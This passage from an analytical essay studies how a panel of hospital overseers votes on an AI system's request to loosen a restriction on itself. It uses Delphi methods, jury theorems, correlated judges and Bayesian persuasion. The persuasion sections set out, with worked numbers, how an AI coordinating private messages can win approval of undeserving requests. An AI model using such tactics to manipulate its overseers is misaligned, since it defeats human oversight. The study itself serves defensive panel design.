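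A European panel took nearly the opposite view. In *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), 80% of respondents disagreed that European policy should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. The two panels answered different questions about different political systems, so comparing them is not a clean test of reproducibility. Americans who doubt that Congress will act can favour voluntary standards without thinking them better in principle. The European panel also had only two members from industry in its first round and one in its second, so anyone citing expert opinion on AI regulation should say which experts were surveyed.

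### The policy Delphi

The European study was a policy Delphi, a variant that Murray Turoff described in 1970 for questions without a single correct answer. Its organisers want to bring out the full range of positions and the assumptions behind them, so they recruit people who are likely to disagree. A policy Delphi that ends with two opposed camps has succeeded if each camp's reasons are clear enough for the other to answer, though the same result would look like a failure in a conventional Delphi.

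Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people and heard from 29 over two rounds. The respondents rated many statements on both how likely they were to come true and how desirable that would be. For example, 86% thought robust international governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it was likely. A single question about whether they "supported" such governance would have mixed their hopes with their forecasts.

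Their consensus rule was less helpful. The combined share of the two most popular neighbouring answers counted as high consensus above 80%, medium above 70% and low above 60%. On whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on more capable models, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral midpoint, which counted as high consensus. A hospital that counted neutral answers this way could claim broad agreement with a proposal when half of the people it counted as agreeing had no view on it.

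The second round consisted mostly of new questions, some of the respondents were new, and nobody saw the first-round results in full. This helped widen the range of opinion, but the study cannot show whether anyone changed their mind after hearing the other side. A better second round for the hospital's dispute would show everyone each position in its supporters' own words and ask for the best objection to it. The supporters would reply in the third round. An overseer who believes that patients own their results would have to explain why a doctor may ever delay them, and one who wants to keep the ban would have to explain why adults cannot decide for themselves how to receive bad news.

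A policy Delphi suits a moral dispute better than a median does. If four overseers rated "patients have a right to immediate results" at 9 and the other three rated it at 1, the median would be 9, which would hide the disagreement. However, a policy Delphi does not decide anything, so the hospital still needs a vote, or someone with the authority to choose, once the positions are clear.

Saeri and colleagues ran into the problem with a moral question, the risk that people will mistreat AI systems. Their severity scale covered only harms to people, so they asked the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. The experts found this difficult, and when they assigned responsibility, they disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to humans. The researchers sensibly left these ratings out of their main figures, but a policy Delphi would have started by exploring that disagreement.

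### Separating the facts from the value judgment

Like the hospital's question, most policy questions are part factual and part moral, and a panel can handle the two parts separately.

Suppose the panel estimates that lifting the ban would spare 40 patients a year from harm caused by delay, but would seriously frighten 600 others with results that turn out to mean nothing. Those estimates are questions for a Delphi or IDEA panel, while how many such frights are worth accepting to spare one patient from harm is a value judgment. The seven overseers make that judgment privately before they see the estimates, because someone who already knows the figures can choose the answer that leads to the decision they want.

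The seven overseers' answers are 2, 5, 8, 12, 20, 50 and "any number". The last comes from an overseer who thinks patients have a right to their results whatever the consequences. There are 600 frights for 40 harms avoided, or 15 frights per harm avoided. Three overseers accept that ratio and four do not, so the ban stays.

Suppose a check of the records raises the estimate of harms avoided from 40 to 60. The price falls to 10, the overseer who said 12 changes their vote, and the panel lifts the ban by four votes to three. Nobody's values have changed, and the hospital can see that the decision changed because one estimate did. It can also see which overseers will not change their votes whatever the estimate. A yes-or-no vote would have shown only that someone had switched.

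Researchers do not always separate value judgments from factual ones. Saeri and colleagues defined an organisation's responsibility for a risk by combining how far it should lead the response, how capable it is of responding, and how much it contributes to the harm. The first is a value judgment and the other two are factual. Two experts may therefore both rate a government's responsibility at 4 for opposite reasons, one believing it has a duty it cannot fulfil and the other believing it has the means but no special duty.

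The separation is never complete, because someone has to define a harm or a serious fright before anyone can count them. The overseers should settle these definitions themselves in an open first round.

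## Why separated overseers can still err together

A private ballot alone doesn't make the overseers' errors independent, because they all see the same argument from the AI and it can mislead them in the same way. Unless their errors are independent, their votes aren't separate pieces of evidence, and a large majority isn't reassuring.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual case for trusting majorities goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group that chooses by majority between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is more than a half. Members are right or wrong independently, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that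 the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties).

Suppose the hospital asks its overseers whether the ban harms more patients than it protects, and each has a 70% chance (*p*) of being right. With three overseers, the majority is right if two or all three are right, which has a probability of *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or 78%. With nine overseers, a similar calculation gives 90%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that comes up correct 70% of the time. With many overseers, the share of correct votes will be close to 70%, which is well above half.

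The theorem also implies that when each overseer is more likely to be wrong than right, adding overseers makes the majority less likely to be right. If each has only a 30% chance of being right, a majority of nine is right about 10% of the time, and a very large panel is almost certainly wrong.

### Causal and probabilistic independence

Secret votes may not be independent in the sense Condorcet needed, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain in *Independent Opinions?*. Opinions are causally independent if none affects another, and probabilistically independent if none carries information about another. Separating overseers secures causal independence, but a common cause can still make their opinions correlated.

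Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a jury whose members see more good in a defendant when the sun is shining. If one juror thinks the defendant is innocent, the weather is more likely to be sunny, so the other jurors are more likely to think the same, even if they have not spoken to each other.

Competent people tend to agree because they are responding to the same facts, so correlation between their judgments is not always a bad sign. A better requirement than full independence is conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is known, one member's judgment gives no further information about another's. The jury theorem still holds under this weaker requirement if each member is more likely than not to be right whichever answer is true.

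The hospital's case can be drawn as a diagram in which arrows show influence. An arrow runs from the truth about the ban to each of the nine overseers' judgments, because every overseer has seen something of how the ban works. Open discussion would add arrows between the judgments, and private voting leaves those out. Arrows also run from the AI system's argument to all nine judgments. There may be another from the truth to the argument, if the system argues differently when the facts are different. Keeping the overseers apart removes none of the arrows that start at the argument.

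Suppose we know that the ban is right, and the first overseer votes to lift it. This suggests the argument is misleading and persuasive, so we should expect the second to vote to lift the ban too. Their judgments are not conditionally independent, even though the two have never communicated.

Dietrich and Spiekermann restore independence by holding fixed both the truth and every common cause of the votes. Once we know exactly what the AI argued, we can learn nothing more about the second overseer's vote from the first's. But this undermines Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. An overseer who is right on most questions may be more likely to be wrong after reading a particular misleading argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. The more circumstances we hold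 fixed to make votes independent, the less plausible it is that voters are reliable in all of them.

### When everyone reads the same evidence

*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) examines how Condorcet's jury theorem changes when jurors share one body of evidence. Condorcet's model gives each juror a separate clue to the truth, so a larger jury has more clues. In Dietrich and List's model, all the jurors interpret the same clues. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, a hundred jurors may each interpret the hair differently, but they have no more evidence than one juror about how it got there.

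They define the ideal vote as the vote of a perfect interpreter who sees all the evidence but not the truth. The evidence is misleading when the ideal vote is wrong. Their model makes three assumptions:

- The jurors' votes depend on the truth only through the evidence.
- Whatever the evidence, each juror is more likely than not to vote as the perfect interpreter would.
- Given the evidence, the jurors' votes are independent.

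As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal vote, so its chance of being correct approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, a very large jury will be right about 90% of the time, however skilled its members are.

The hospital could be worse off than this. A perfect reader would spot the bad premise in the AI's argument, so the evidence might not be misleading at all in Dietrich and List's sense. But they assume that most real readers agree with the perfect one, and most won't when an argument is persuasive and its flaw is hidden. A large panel would then settle on the wrong answer even though a careful enough reading leads to the right one.

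A theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows for this. They divide problems into easy ones, on which each person is right with probability *p*, and hard ones, on which the probability is only 1 − *p*. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority tends to the proportion of easy problems. For the hospital, the limit is the probability that the argument does not mislead most of its readers.

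### Nine overseers and one argument

The figures in this example are invented. Nine overseers who have not heard from the AI are each right 70% of the time, independently, so their majority is right 90% of the time. Then all nine hear the same argument from the AI. The argument is sound 80% of the time, and each overseer is then right 90% of the time. The other 20% of the time it is misleading, and each overseer is right only 30% of the time. In either case, their errors are independent of one another.

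The average overseer's accuracy rises from 70% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, but the majority's accuracy falls to 82%. The majority is right 99.9% of the time when the case is sound and 9.9% of the time when it is misleading.

| Number of overseers | Majority right without the AI | Majority right after hearing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 82% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% |
| 9 | 90% | 82% |
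| 15 | 95% | 81% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

As the panel grows beyond five, the figure in the right-hand column falls slowly towards 80%, the probability that the AI's case is sound. A large panel is almost always right when the case is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. A small panel sometimes resists a misleading case by luck, but this becomes less likely as members are added. Dietrich and Spiekermann noted that larger crowds can be less wise, even if most problems are easy, when people's accuracy on easy and hard problems is not equally far from 50%. Here, each member's accuracy is 40 points above 50% on sound cases and 20 points below it on misleading ones.

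The hospital could easily miss the damage. With these accuracy figures, hearing the AI's case helps the average overseer if the case is sound more than 67% of the time, but it helps a nine-person panel that decides by majority only if the case is sound more than 89% of the time. Between those rates, a trial that tested overseers one at a time would show that the AI improves their judgment, even though it makes the panel's decisions worse.

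The result depends heavily on how much a misleading case lowers accuracy. If overseers who heard one were still right 55% of the time, the majority of nine would be right 92% of the time, slightly more often than without the AI. A larger panel would do better still, because each overseer would still be more likely to be right than wrong.

*Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, reports a result about opinion leaders that shows how much deference a panel can tolerate. Suppose each member adopts the leader's view with probability *f* and otherwise relies on her own judgment, which is right with probability *p*. When the leader is wrong, she votes correctly only if she ignores the leader and is right by herself, which has probability (1 − *f*) × *p*. A large panel will usually outvote a wrong leader only if this probability exceeds a half, so *f* must be below 1 − 1/(2*p*).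 With *p* at 70%, the limit is about 29%. If the leader is an AI and overseers follow it more often than that, a large panel will usually be wrong whenever the AI is.

The comparison somewhat overstates the harm the AI does, because nine real overseers would not be independent even without it. They work in the same hospital, read the same records and learned from similar textbooks, so their majority would probably be right less than 90% of the time even without the AI's influence.

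### What the votes look like from outside

The hospital sees only the votes, so it cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) make this point in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* about people who consult several AI systems, but the same mathematics applies to human panels.

In the illustration, nine independent overseers vote unanimously 4% of the time, and about one unanimous vote in 2,050 is wrong. After hearing the AI, they are unanimous 32% of the time, and one unanimous vote in 39 is wrong. Unanimity is still good evidence, but much weaker than it would be from independent overseers. A hospital may not give it less weight for that reason. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as if they were independent.

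Too little disagreement can also be a sign that overseers are not independent. Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as visibly split if at least two members are on each side. Nine independent overseers who are each right 70% of the time split about 80% of the time, so a split does not indicate a problem. After hearing the AI, they split only 34% of the time. Their average accuracy also rises to 78%, which explains part of the drop, but nine independent overseers with that accuracy would still split 62% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortfall a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence of dependence once they have ruled out other explanations, such as easy questions.

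With these figures, the overseers split 23% of the time after a sound case and 80% of the time after a misleading one, so a split raises the probability that the AI's case is misleading from 20% to 47%. But a split would no longer be a warning if misleading cases were persuasive enough to leave each overseer with a 10% chance of being right. The panel would then agree on the wrong answer as often as it agrees on the right one after a sound case.

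### How many judgments a panel is worth

The effective number of judgments expresses this loss in a single figure. Suppose the errors of *n* overseers all have the same variance *s*², and every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*. The variance of their average is (*s*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of *m* independent judgments would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. The two are equal when

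*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r*, the correlation between two overseers' errors, is 0, nine overseers count as nine independent ones. They count as 5 if *r* is 0.1 and as 1.8 if it is 0.5. The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, however many overseers are added, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand count as fewer than two. In the illustration with the AI, *r* is 0.34, so the nine overseers count as 2.4, and adding more could not raise that above 3.

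The formula describes the scatter of an average, so it does not give the probability that a majority is right. It also does not detect an error that everyone makes by the same amount on every question, because correlation only measures how errors vary together. The hospital cannot estimate *r* from nine votes on one question, because it would need the same people's answers to many questions whose correct answers are known.

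Researchers do have such records for AI judges, and three papers from 2026 apply the formula to them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* covers nine judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* covers ten that chose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* covers 21 judge configurations used to check product labels for online shops.

| Paper | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
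| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of this overlap presumably comes from items that are hard for any judge. In the product study, configurations from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for different families. Mixing families helps, but much shared error remains. An overseer who asks a second AI system to check the first one's argument should not count the answer as a fully independent second opinion.

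### Three models and a crowd of forecasters

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether AI models share errors and whether people pick up those errors. He asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference to the correlation.

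By the formula, three forecasters with this correlation count as about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). The correlation probably overstates how similar the models' judgments are. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, scored as 1 or 0, and all three models share the outcome. If two forecasters each tossed their own coin to choose between 40% and 60%, on events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96 simply because they forecast the same events. Holding the outcome fixed, as conditional independence requires, would remove this effect. Spiro compares his correlation with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

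His other evidence of shared error is easier to interpret. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so consulting all three would not have corrected the error.

To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' later answers, but they also moved towards the true outcomes. Once Spiro allowed for that, he could detect no separate influence from the models.

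This null result is weak evidence that people are immune. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The models' forecasts were generated in 2025, so they may differ from what a forecaster would have gotten from ChatGPT in early 2023. The data also don't record who consulted a model. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the models, so they had good reason to ignore the models. Hospital overseers might not have that advantage over an AI system with access to the hospital's records.

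Spiro also found that even before ChatGPT existed, the community had overestimated much the same kinds of events as the models. The pattern rests on only five categories of question and narrowly misses statistical significance. If the pattern is real, the models probably learned these biases from what people wrote. An AI that agrees with the overseers' first impression may then be repeating a mistake they already share.

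### What shared advice does to people

Experiments that give many people the same AI advice are closer to the hospital's problem. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) found in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* that AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their choices more alike. Simulations based on their data suggested that groups of advised people would be far less effective than groups without AI, the same pattern as in the nine-overseer illustration.

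In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. Subtracting their published differences shows that ordinary AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so people gained on balance.

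These effects are much smaller than those in the illustration, where a sound case adds 20 points and a misleading one takes away 40. Advice that overseers mostly ignore does little to make their errors coincide. If they started at 70% accuracy on every question and moved only 5 points either way, the AI would add a correlation of about 0.01, and nine overseers would still be worth more than eight independent ones.

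However, people may already be close to the 50% threshold on the questions the AI gets wrong. According to Berger and colleagues, the AI was wrong in about 23% of cases, and in 13% of all cases it wrongly disagreed with a person who was right. Unaided people were therefore right in roughly 57% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Taking off 5 points leaves 52%. But Berger and colleagues also report that people kept their correct answer in 80% of these disagreements, which would leave only about 45%. This arithmetic is too rough to show which side of 50% they end up on, but it suggests that people and AI systems find some of the same cases hard. An AI may therefore give bad advice on cases where the panel's members are already close to 50%.

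The best evidence that shared advice can make errors less alike comes from a teaching hospital in China. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 336 medical trainees classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. Some trainees saw the predictions of an AI system, which was right on 25 of the scans. The researchers then worked out how every possible committee of three from the same group would have voted, and measured how far its accuracy fell short of what three independent people of the same ability would achieve. They call this shortfall the dependence penalty.

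| When trainees had the AI | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Dependence penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 5.1 |
| While classifying the scans | 75.5% | 82.6% | 2.3 |
| Only in earlier training | 71.0% | 73.3% | 6.4 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 2.0 |

The trainees who saw the AI's predictions as they worked became more accurate, and their errors became closer to independent. A likely reason is that without the AI they made the same beginners' mistakes on the same scans. The AI was usually right, so it corrected many of these shared mistakes and added fewer of its own.

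Trainees who had the AI only while classifying also rejected its answer on 67% of the cases it got wrong. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one meant choosing the right one. Their average accuracy on these cases was therefore above 50%, where a majority vote helps. But that average covers only five scans, and most trainees may have followed the AI on one or two of them.

The trainees who had the AI only in training judged the scans without it, but they had all learned from the same AI-annotated examples. Their penalty was slightly larger than that of the trainees who never had the AI, so removing the AI before the vote does not remove it as a common cause of error.

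He and colleagues told the trainees that the AI could be wrong, and the AI gave them predictions and measurements rather than arguing for a particular decision. The hospital's AI argues for lifting a restriction on itself, and it can choose which facts to mention or give each overseer different ones. These experiments do not show how much such an argument would sway people, and the size of that effect determines whether nine votes are worth nearly nine judgments or fewer than three.

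### If there is no correct answer

The jury theorem assumes that one option is correct before anyone votes. There may be no correct answer to whether patients have a right to their results. If there isn't, the 82% in the illustration doesn't apply to that question.

Dietrich and Spiekermann answer that much depends on how the question is worded. Asking British voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union invites a preference, while asking whether membership is better for the country invites a judgment that could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a moral answer can be correct even if it does not exist independently of people. A society could have worked it out for itself, provided it did so before the vote. The hospital could ask whether the ban is consistent with the principles of patient care it has already adopted. That question is more likely to have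 a correct answer, but it leaves open whether the principles are right.

People who think moral questions have no correct answers still have reason to worry about a shared argument. A hospital that asks nine people for a moral judgment wants to know what each of them values. If the argument persuaded most of them by overstating how many patients are harmed by waiting, the vote rests on a factual error. The vote is also suspect if the overseers would have decided the other way after reading an equally well-written case for keeping the ban, because their votes then depend more on which argument they read than on what they value.

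## What changes when the AI addresses each overseer in private

In the illustration where the majority of nine overseers became less accurate, all nine heard the same argument. An AI system that talks to each overseer alone (private address) can tell each of them something different. Under shared address, every overseer sees everything the AI says to any of them.

In theory, addressing each overseer in private makes a panel that votes by majority easier to persuade, even though no overseer can sway another, as long as the overseers don't compare what they heard.

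### The persuasion model

Economists study this problem with a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, developed for one sender and one receiver. The sender wants the receiver to act in a certain way whatever the truth is, and chooses how much of the truth to reveal. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the steps for several receivers:

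1. The sender publicly commits to a strategy, a rule that fixes which messages it will send in which circumstances. The rule can include an element of chance.
2. The sender learns the truth.
3. It sends each receiver the message that the rule prescribes.
4. Each receiver works out what the message implies about the truth, knowing the rule, and does what seems best.

The receivers are hard to fool because they know what the sender wants, know how often its messages mislead, and reason without error. The sender can still benefit by choosing which cases look alike to them.

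### Three overseers and one request

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) gives an example in which a government lobbies a committee of three. The same numbers fit a small hospital panel in which an AI system asks three overseers for a permission and needs two approvals. Requests of this kind deserve approval with probability 0.3. The AI knows which ones do, but wants all of them approved. Each overseer approves a request if she thinks the probability that it deserves approval is at least 0.5.

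If 30 of 100 such requests deserve approval, the overseers refuse all 100 when the AI says nothing and approve those 30 when it always tells the truth.

Under shared address, the AI can do better by recommending every deserving request and some undeserving ones. If it recommends an undeserving request with probability *x*, the chance that a recommended request is deserving is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*). This is at least 0.5 when *x* is at most 3/7. The AI therefore recommends all 30 deserving requests and 30 of the 70 undeserving ones, and the overseers approve all 60.

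Private messages don't help the AI if it draws each one independently. Suppose each overseer receives a recommendation for an undeserving request with probability 3/7. At least two of the three receive one with probability 3 × (3/7)² × (4/7) + (3/7)³, or 39%. The AI then wins with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.39, or about 58%, slightly less often than when it sends all three the same message.

The gain comes from coordinating the private messages. When a request is deserving, the AI recommends it to all three overseers. When it is undeserving, the AI does one of two things:

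- In 9 cases out of 14, it picks two overseers at random, recommends the request to them, and advises the third to refuse.
- In the other 5 cases, it advises all three to refuse.

Each overseer then receives a recommendation for an undeserving request with probability 2/3 × 9/14, which is 3/7 again. When she receives a recommendation, the chance that the request is deserving is still 0.5, so she approves it. But the AI now wins 75% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14).

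The extra 15 points come from using fewer misleading recommendations on each undeserving request. Over 100 requests, each of the three overseers will tolerate 30 misleading recommendations before she stops believing them, so the AI can make 90 in total. Under shared address, it uses three on each undeserving request it wins, although two approvals would be enough, so it wins 30 such requests. Under private address, it uses only two on each and wins 45.

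| How the AI communicates | Requests approved, out of 100 | Undeserving requests approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says nothing | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| It always tells the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Shared address | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Private address, independent messages | 58 | 28 | 72 |
| Private address, coordinated messages | 75 | 45 | 55 |

When the AI coordinates its private messages to the overseers, the panel would make better decisions if it refused everything without reading it. Yet each overseer is still right 70% of the time, the same as when the AI addresses them all together, so an audit that checked the overseers one by one would find no difference between coordinated private messages and shared ones.

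If the hospital required unanimity, the AI would again need three misleading recommendations for each undeserving request, and its success rate would fall back to 60%. In Kerman and colleagues' general formula, the AI's best success rate under private address is *p* × (*n* + *k*) / *k*, capped at 100%, where *p* is the probability that a request is deserving and *k* is the number of approvals the AI needs from *n* overseers. With *p* at 0.3 and majority voting, the rate is 75% for three overseers, 80% for five and 84% for nine, and it approaches 90% as the panel grows. Under shared address, it is 60% for a panel of any size.

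Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, found that the sender should make its recommendations coincide as much as possible when each extra supporter is worth more to it the more supporters it already has. With three overseers, a unanimity rule meets this condition because the first two approvals are worthless without the third, but majority rule does not because a third approval adds nothing to the first two.

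### Overseers who want different things

The three overseers have the same aims and doubts. Private address can make a much larger difference when overseers' interests conflict. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) describes an election that a sender always wins with private messages but never with public ones.

In a hospital version, a permission would help the patients of one ward and burden those of two others. Each ward is equally likely to benefit, and only the AI knows which one would. The panel has two overseers from each ward and a seventh who favours the permission in any case, and the permission needs four approvals to pass. An overseer who approves gains half a point if their ward benefits and loses a full point if it does not.

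When the AI addresses each overseer in private, it recommends the permission to the seventh overseer, to both overseers from the ward that benefits, and to one of the other four, chosen at random. An overseer from the first ward knows that she always gets a recommendation if her ward benefits, and gets one a quarter of the time if either of the others does. If she receives one, the chance that her ward benefits is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two-thirds. Her expected gain from approving is 2/3 × 1/2 − 1/3 × 1, which is zero. Under the model's assumption that indifferent overseers do what the AI wants, she approves, and the AI gets its four approvals every time.

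When the AI sends all the overseers the same message, it never gets the approvals it needs. They must come from overseers in at least two wards, and each of these overseers must believe her own ward has at least a two-thirds chance of benefiting. Because all the overseers draw the same conclusion from the message, the probabilities they assign to different wards cannot add up to more than one, and two wards at two-thirds each would exceed that.

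Shared messages are not always this weak. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) gives an example with three voters in which a true statement heard by everyone always wins a majority. Suppose there is one overseer from each of three wards, and none of them knows which ward would benefit from approval. If the proposal is approved, the overseer whose ward benefits gains a point and the other two each lose a point. If it is refused, each overseer loses a quarter of a point, because they all somewhat dislike the present rule. If the AI says nothing, each overseer expects to lose a third of a point by approving, so all three refuse. If it reveals which ward benefits, two refuse. But if it truthfully names one ward that does *not* benefit, the overseers from the other two each see an even chance for their own ward, and both approve.

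The 2019 paper also shows that a computer can efficiently find the best private strategy even for a large election, but that under standard assumptions no efficient method can reliably come close to the best public one. With seven overseers the difference hardly matters, because both calculations are small.

### When overseers compare messages

In the three-overseer example, the coordinated strategy fails if the overseers show each other their messages before they vote. They would see three recommendations for a deserving request and only two for an undeserving one, so the panel would approve only the 30 deserving requests. An AI that expected this would go back to sending everyone the same message and win 60% of the time. Chan, Li and Wang (2015) make the general point in *Discriminatory Persuasion* that private persuasion works no better than public persuasion if all voters can freely share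 their messages.

When the overseers share the messages they receive, the AI loses only the 15-point gain it got from addressing them privately. It still wins twice as often as it deserves to, and half of the requests the panel approves are undeserving. All three overseers then reason from the same selected evidence, the limit described in the previous section.

Only two overseers on a panel of three need to compare messages to bring the AI's success rate down to 60%. They then know the same things and vote the same way, and their two votes decide the outcome, so the AI has to persuade them as if they were one person.

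In a larger panel, more overseers need to compare their messages. *Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) studies voters with unequal numbers of votes. This applies here because overseers who share all their messages behave like one voter who holds all their votes. In the table, four of seven overseers must approve a request, and a third of requests are deserving. The results combine the paper's example, which is about a company's shareholders, with the formula above.

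| Which overseers compare messages | The AI's best success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| A group of three | 92% |
| A group of three and a separate pair | 89% |
| A group of four | 67% |

When three overseers compare their messages, the AI's chances of getting a request approved don't fall. If a fourth joins them, the chances fall to what they would be if the AI addressed all the overseers together, because the four can block any request. Kerman and Tenev proved more generally that when people vote on their own beliefs, addressing them together is the sender's best option if and only if somebody holds a veto.

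Overseers may also pass on messages selectively, as when one sends a colleague the argument that changed her mind. *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024) models people who forward a message only if it has persuaded them. In this model, a sender who is not trying to avoid risk does at least as well by addressing everyone publicly, unless the sceptics have many more contacts than the believers. The model has infinitely many receivers and no vote, so it is only a rough guide to a panel. An AI might also address groups of overseers separately, for example by writing to the doctors' mailing list and the nurses' list. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) models a sender with several channels, each of which reaches some of the receivers.

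Even if the overseers never discuss their messages, the vote count reveals part of what the AI told them. In the three-overseer example, every 3 to 0 approval is for a deserving request and every 2 to 1 approval is for an undeserving one, so a 2 to 1 tally should alarm the panel. The dissenter has even better information, because the AI advises an overseer to refuse only when the request is undeserving.

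A Delphi that reports only the vote tally could lose this warning. The dissenter would learn that both her colleagues approve, and experiments on feedback have found that people in the minority often move towards the majority. She might change her vote in the second round, and the facilitator would then record unanimous approval of a request that didn't deserve it. If the feedback included reasons, the other two would at least learn that someone had heard a case against the request.

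### Overseers who think about when their vote matters

So far each overseer has voted as if the decision were hers alone, which economists call sincere voting. An overseer who knows the AI's strategy could reason differently. If the request is deserving, all three overseers have received recommendations and it will pass whatever she does. If it is undeserving and she has received a recommendation, exactly one of the others has too, so her vote decides the outcome. Her vote therefore matters only when she should refuse, a problem known as the swing voter's curse.

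The coordinated strategy works on sincere overseers and fails against strategic ones. Kerman and colleagues looked for the best strategy that gives no voter a reason to stop voting sincerely. When a majority is enough, the sender (here, the AI) can do this by persuading one more voter than it needs, so that no single vote is decisive. On a panel of three, the AI must then persuade all three overseers, and it again wins only 60% of the time. On a panel of five where a third of requests are deserving, it persuades four overseers and wins 75% of the time, compared with 67% under shared address and 89% against overseers who vote sincerely.

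Strategic overseers may also differ in how much convincing they need. Chan, Li and Wang show that private address still gives the sender an advantage under majority voting in this case, because it can shift evidence from easily convinced overseers to the others. The advantage can be small. Suppose half of all requests are deserving, and the three overseers need to be 67%, 75% and 80% sure that a request is deserving. By the paper's formulas, the AI wins 66.7% of the time under shared address and 69.4% under private address.

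That result depends on the restriction that persuading more people always takes better evidence. Without that restriction, strategic overseers are easier to persuade than sincere ones. The AI could recommend every request to every overseer 99% of the time and, in the remaining 1%, send carefully chosen messages that make individual votes decisive. A strategic overseer considers only the cases in which her vote is decisive. The recommendation is good enough in those cases, so she approves. A sincere overseer would notice that a recommendation carries almost no information, and refuse.

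*Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), the published successor to that paper, studies voters who pay a personal cost for supporting the proposal. Private communication again raises the sender's chance of success, and the voters with the lowest costs are the most likely to support the proposal when it is wrong. At the hospital, these could be the overseers whom nobody would blame if the permission went badly. But the sender can win every time only if at least one voter would approve without persuasion if the decision were hers alone.

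Real overseers probably reason more like sincere voters than strategic ones. Kerman and Tenev cite many experiments and election studies in which people voted sincerely. Strategic reasoning also requires an overseer to know exactly how the AI coordinates its messages.

### Unknown strategies and private checks

The assumption that overseers know the AI's strategy is the least realistic part of the model. Castiglioni and colleagues defend it on grounds of reputation, since a sender who needs to be believed again has a reason to keep to its strategy. An AI system that makes requests of the same panel every month has that reason. But the overseers can learn its strategy only from requests whose merits later become clear, and the merits of a request that raises a moral question may never become clear.

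An overseer's wrong guess about the AI's strategy can help or hurt the AI. An overseer who thinks it recommends only a tenth of undeserving requests will give a recommended request a 30/37, or 81%, chance of being deserving. If all three think so and the AI in fact recommends everything, it wins every time. If they all assume that it recommends everything, they learn nothing from its recommendations and refuse even the 30 deserving requests. The model's 60% and 75% are therefore the most the AI can achieve against overseers who correctly guess its strategy, and overseers who trust it too much are easier to persuade.

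An overseer who looked only at her own messages would not learn of the coordinated strategy from experience. Whether the AI addresses the overseers together or in private, she receives 60 recommendations in 100 requests, and half of the 60 turn out to be undeserving. Somebody has to compare the three overseers' messages to notice the difference.

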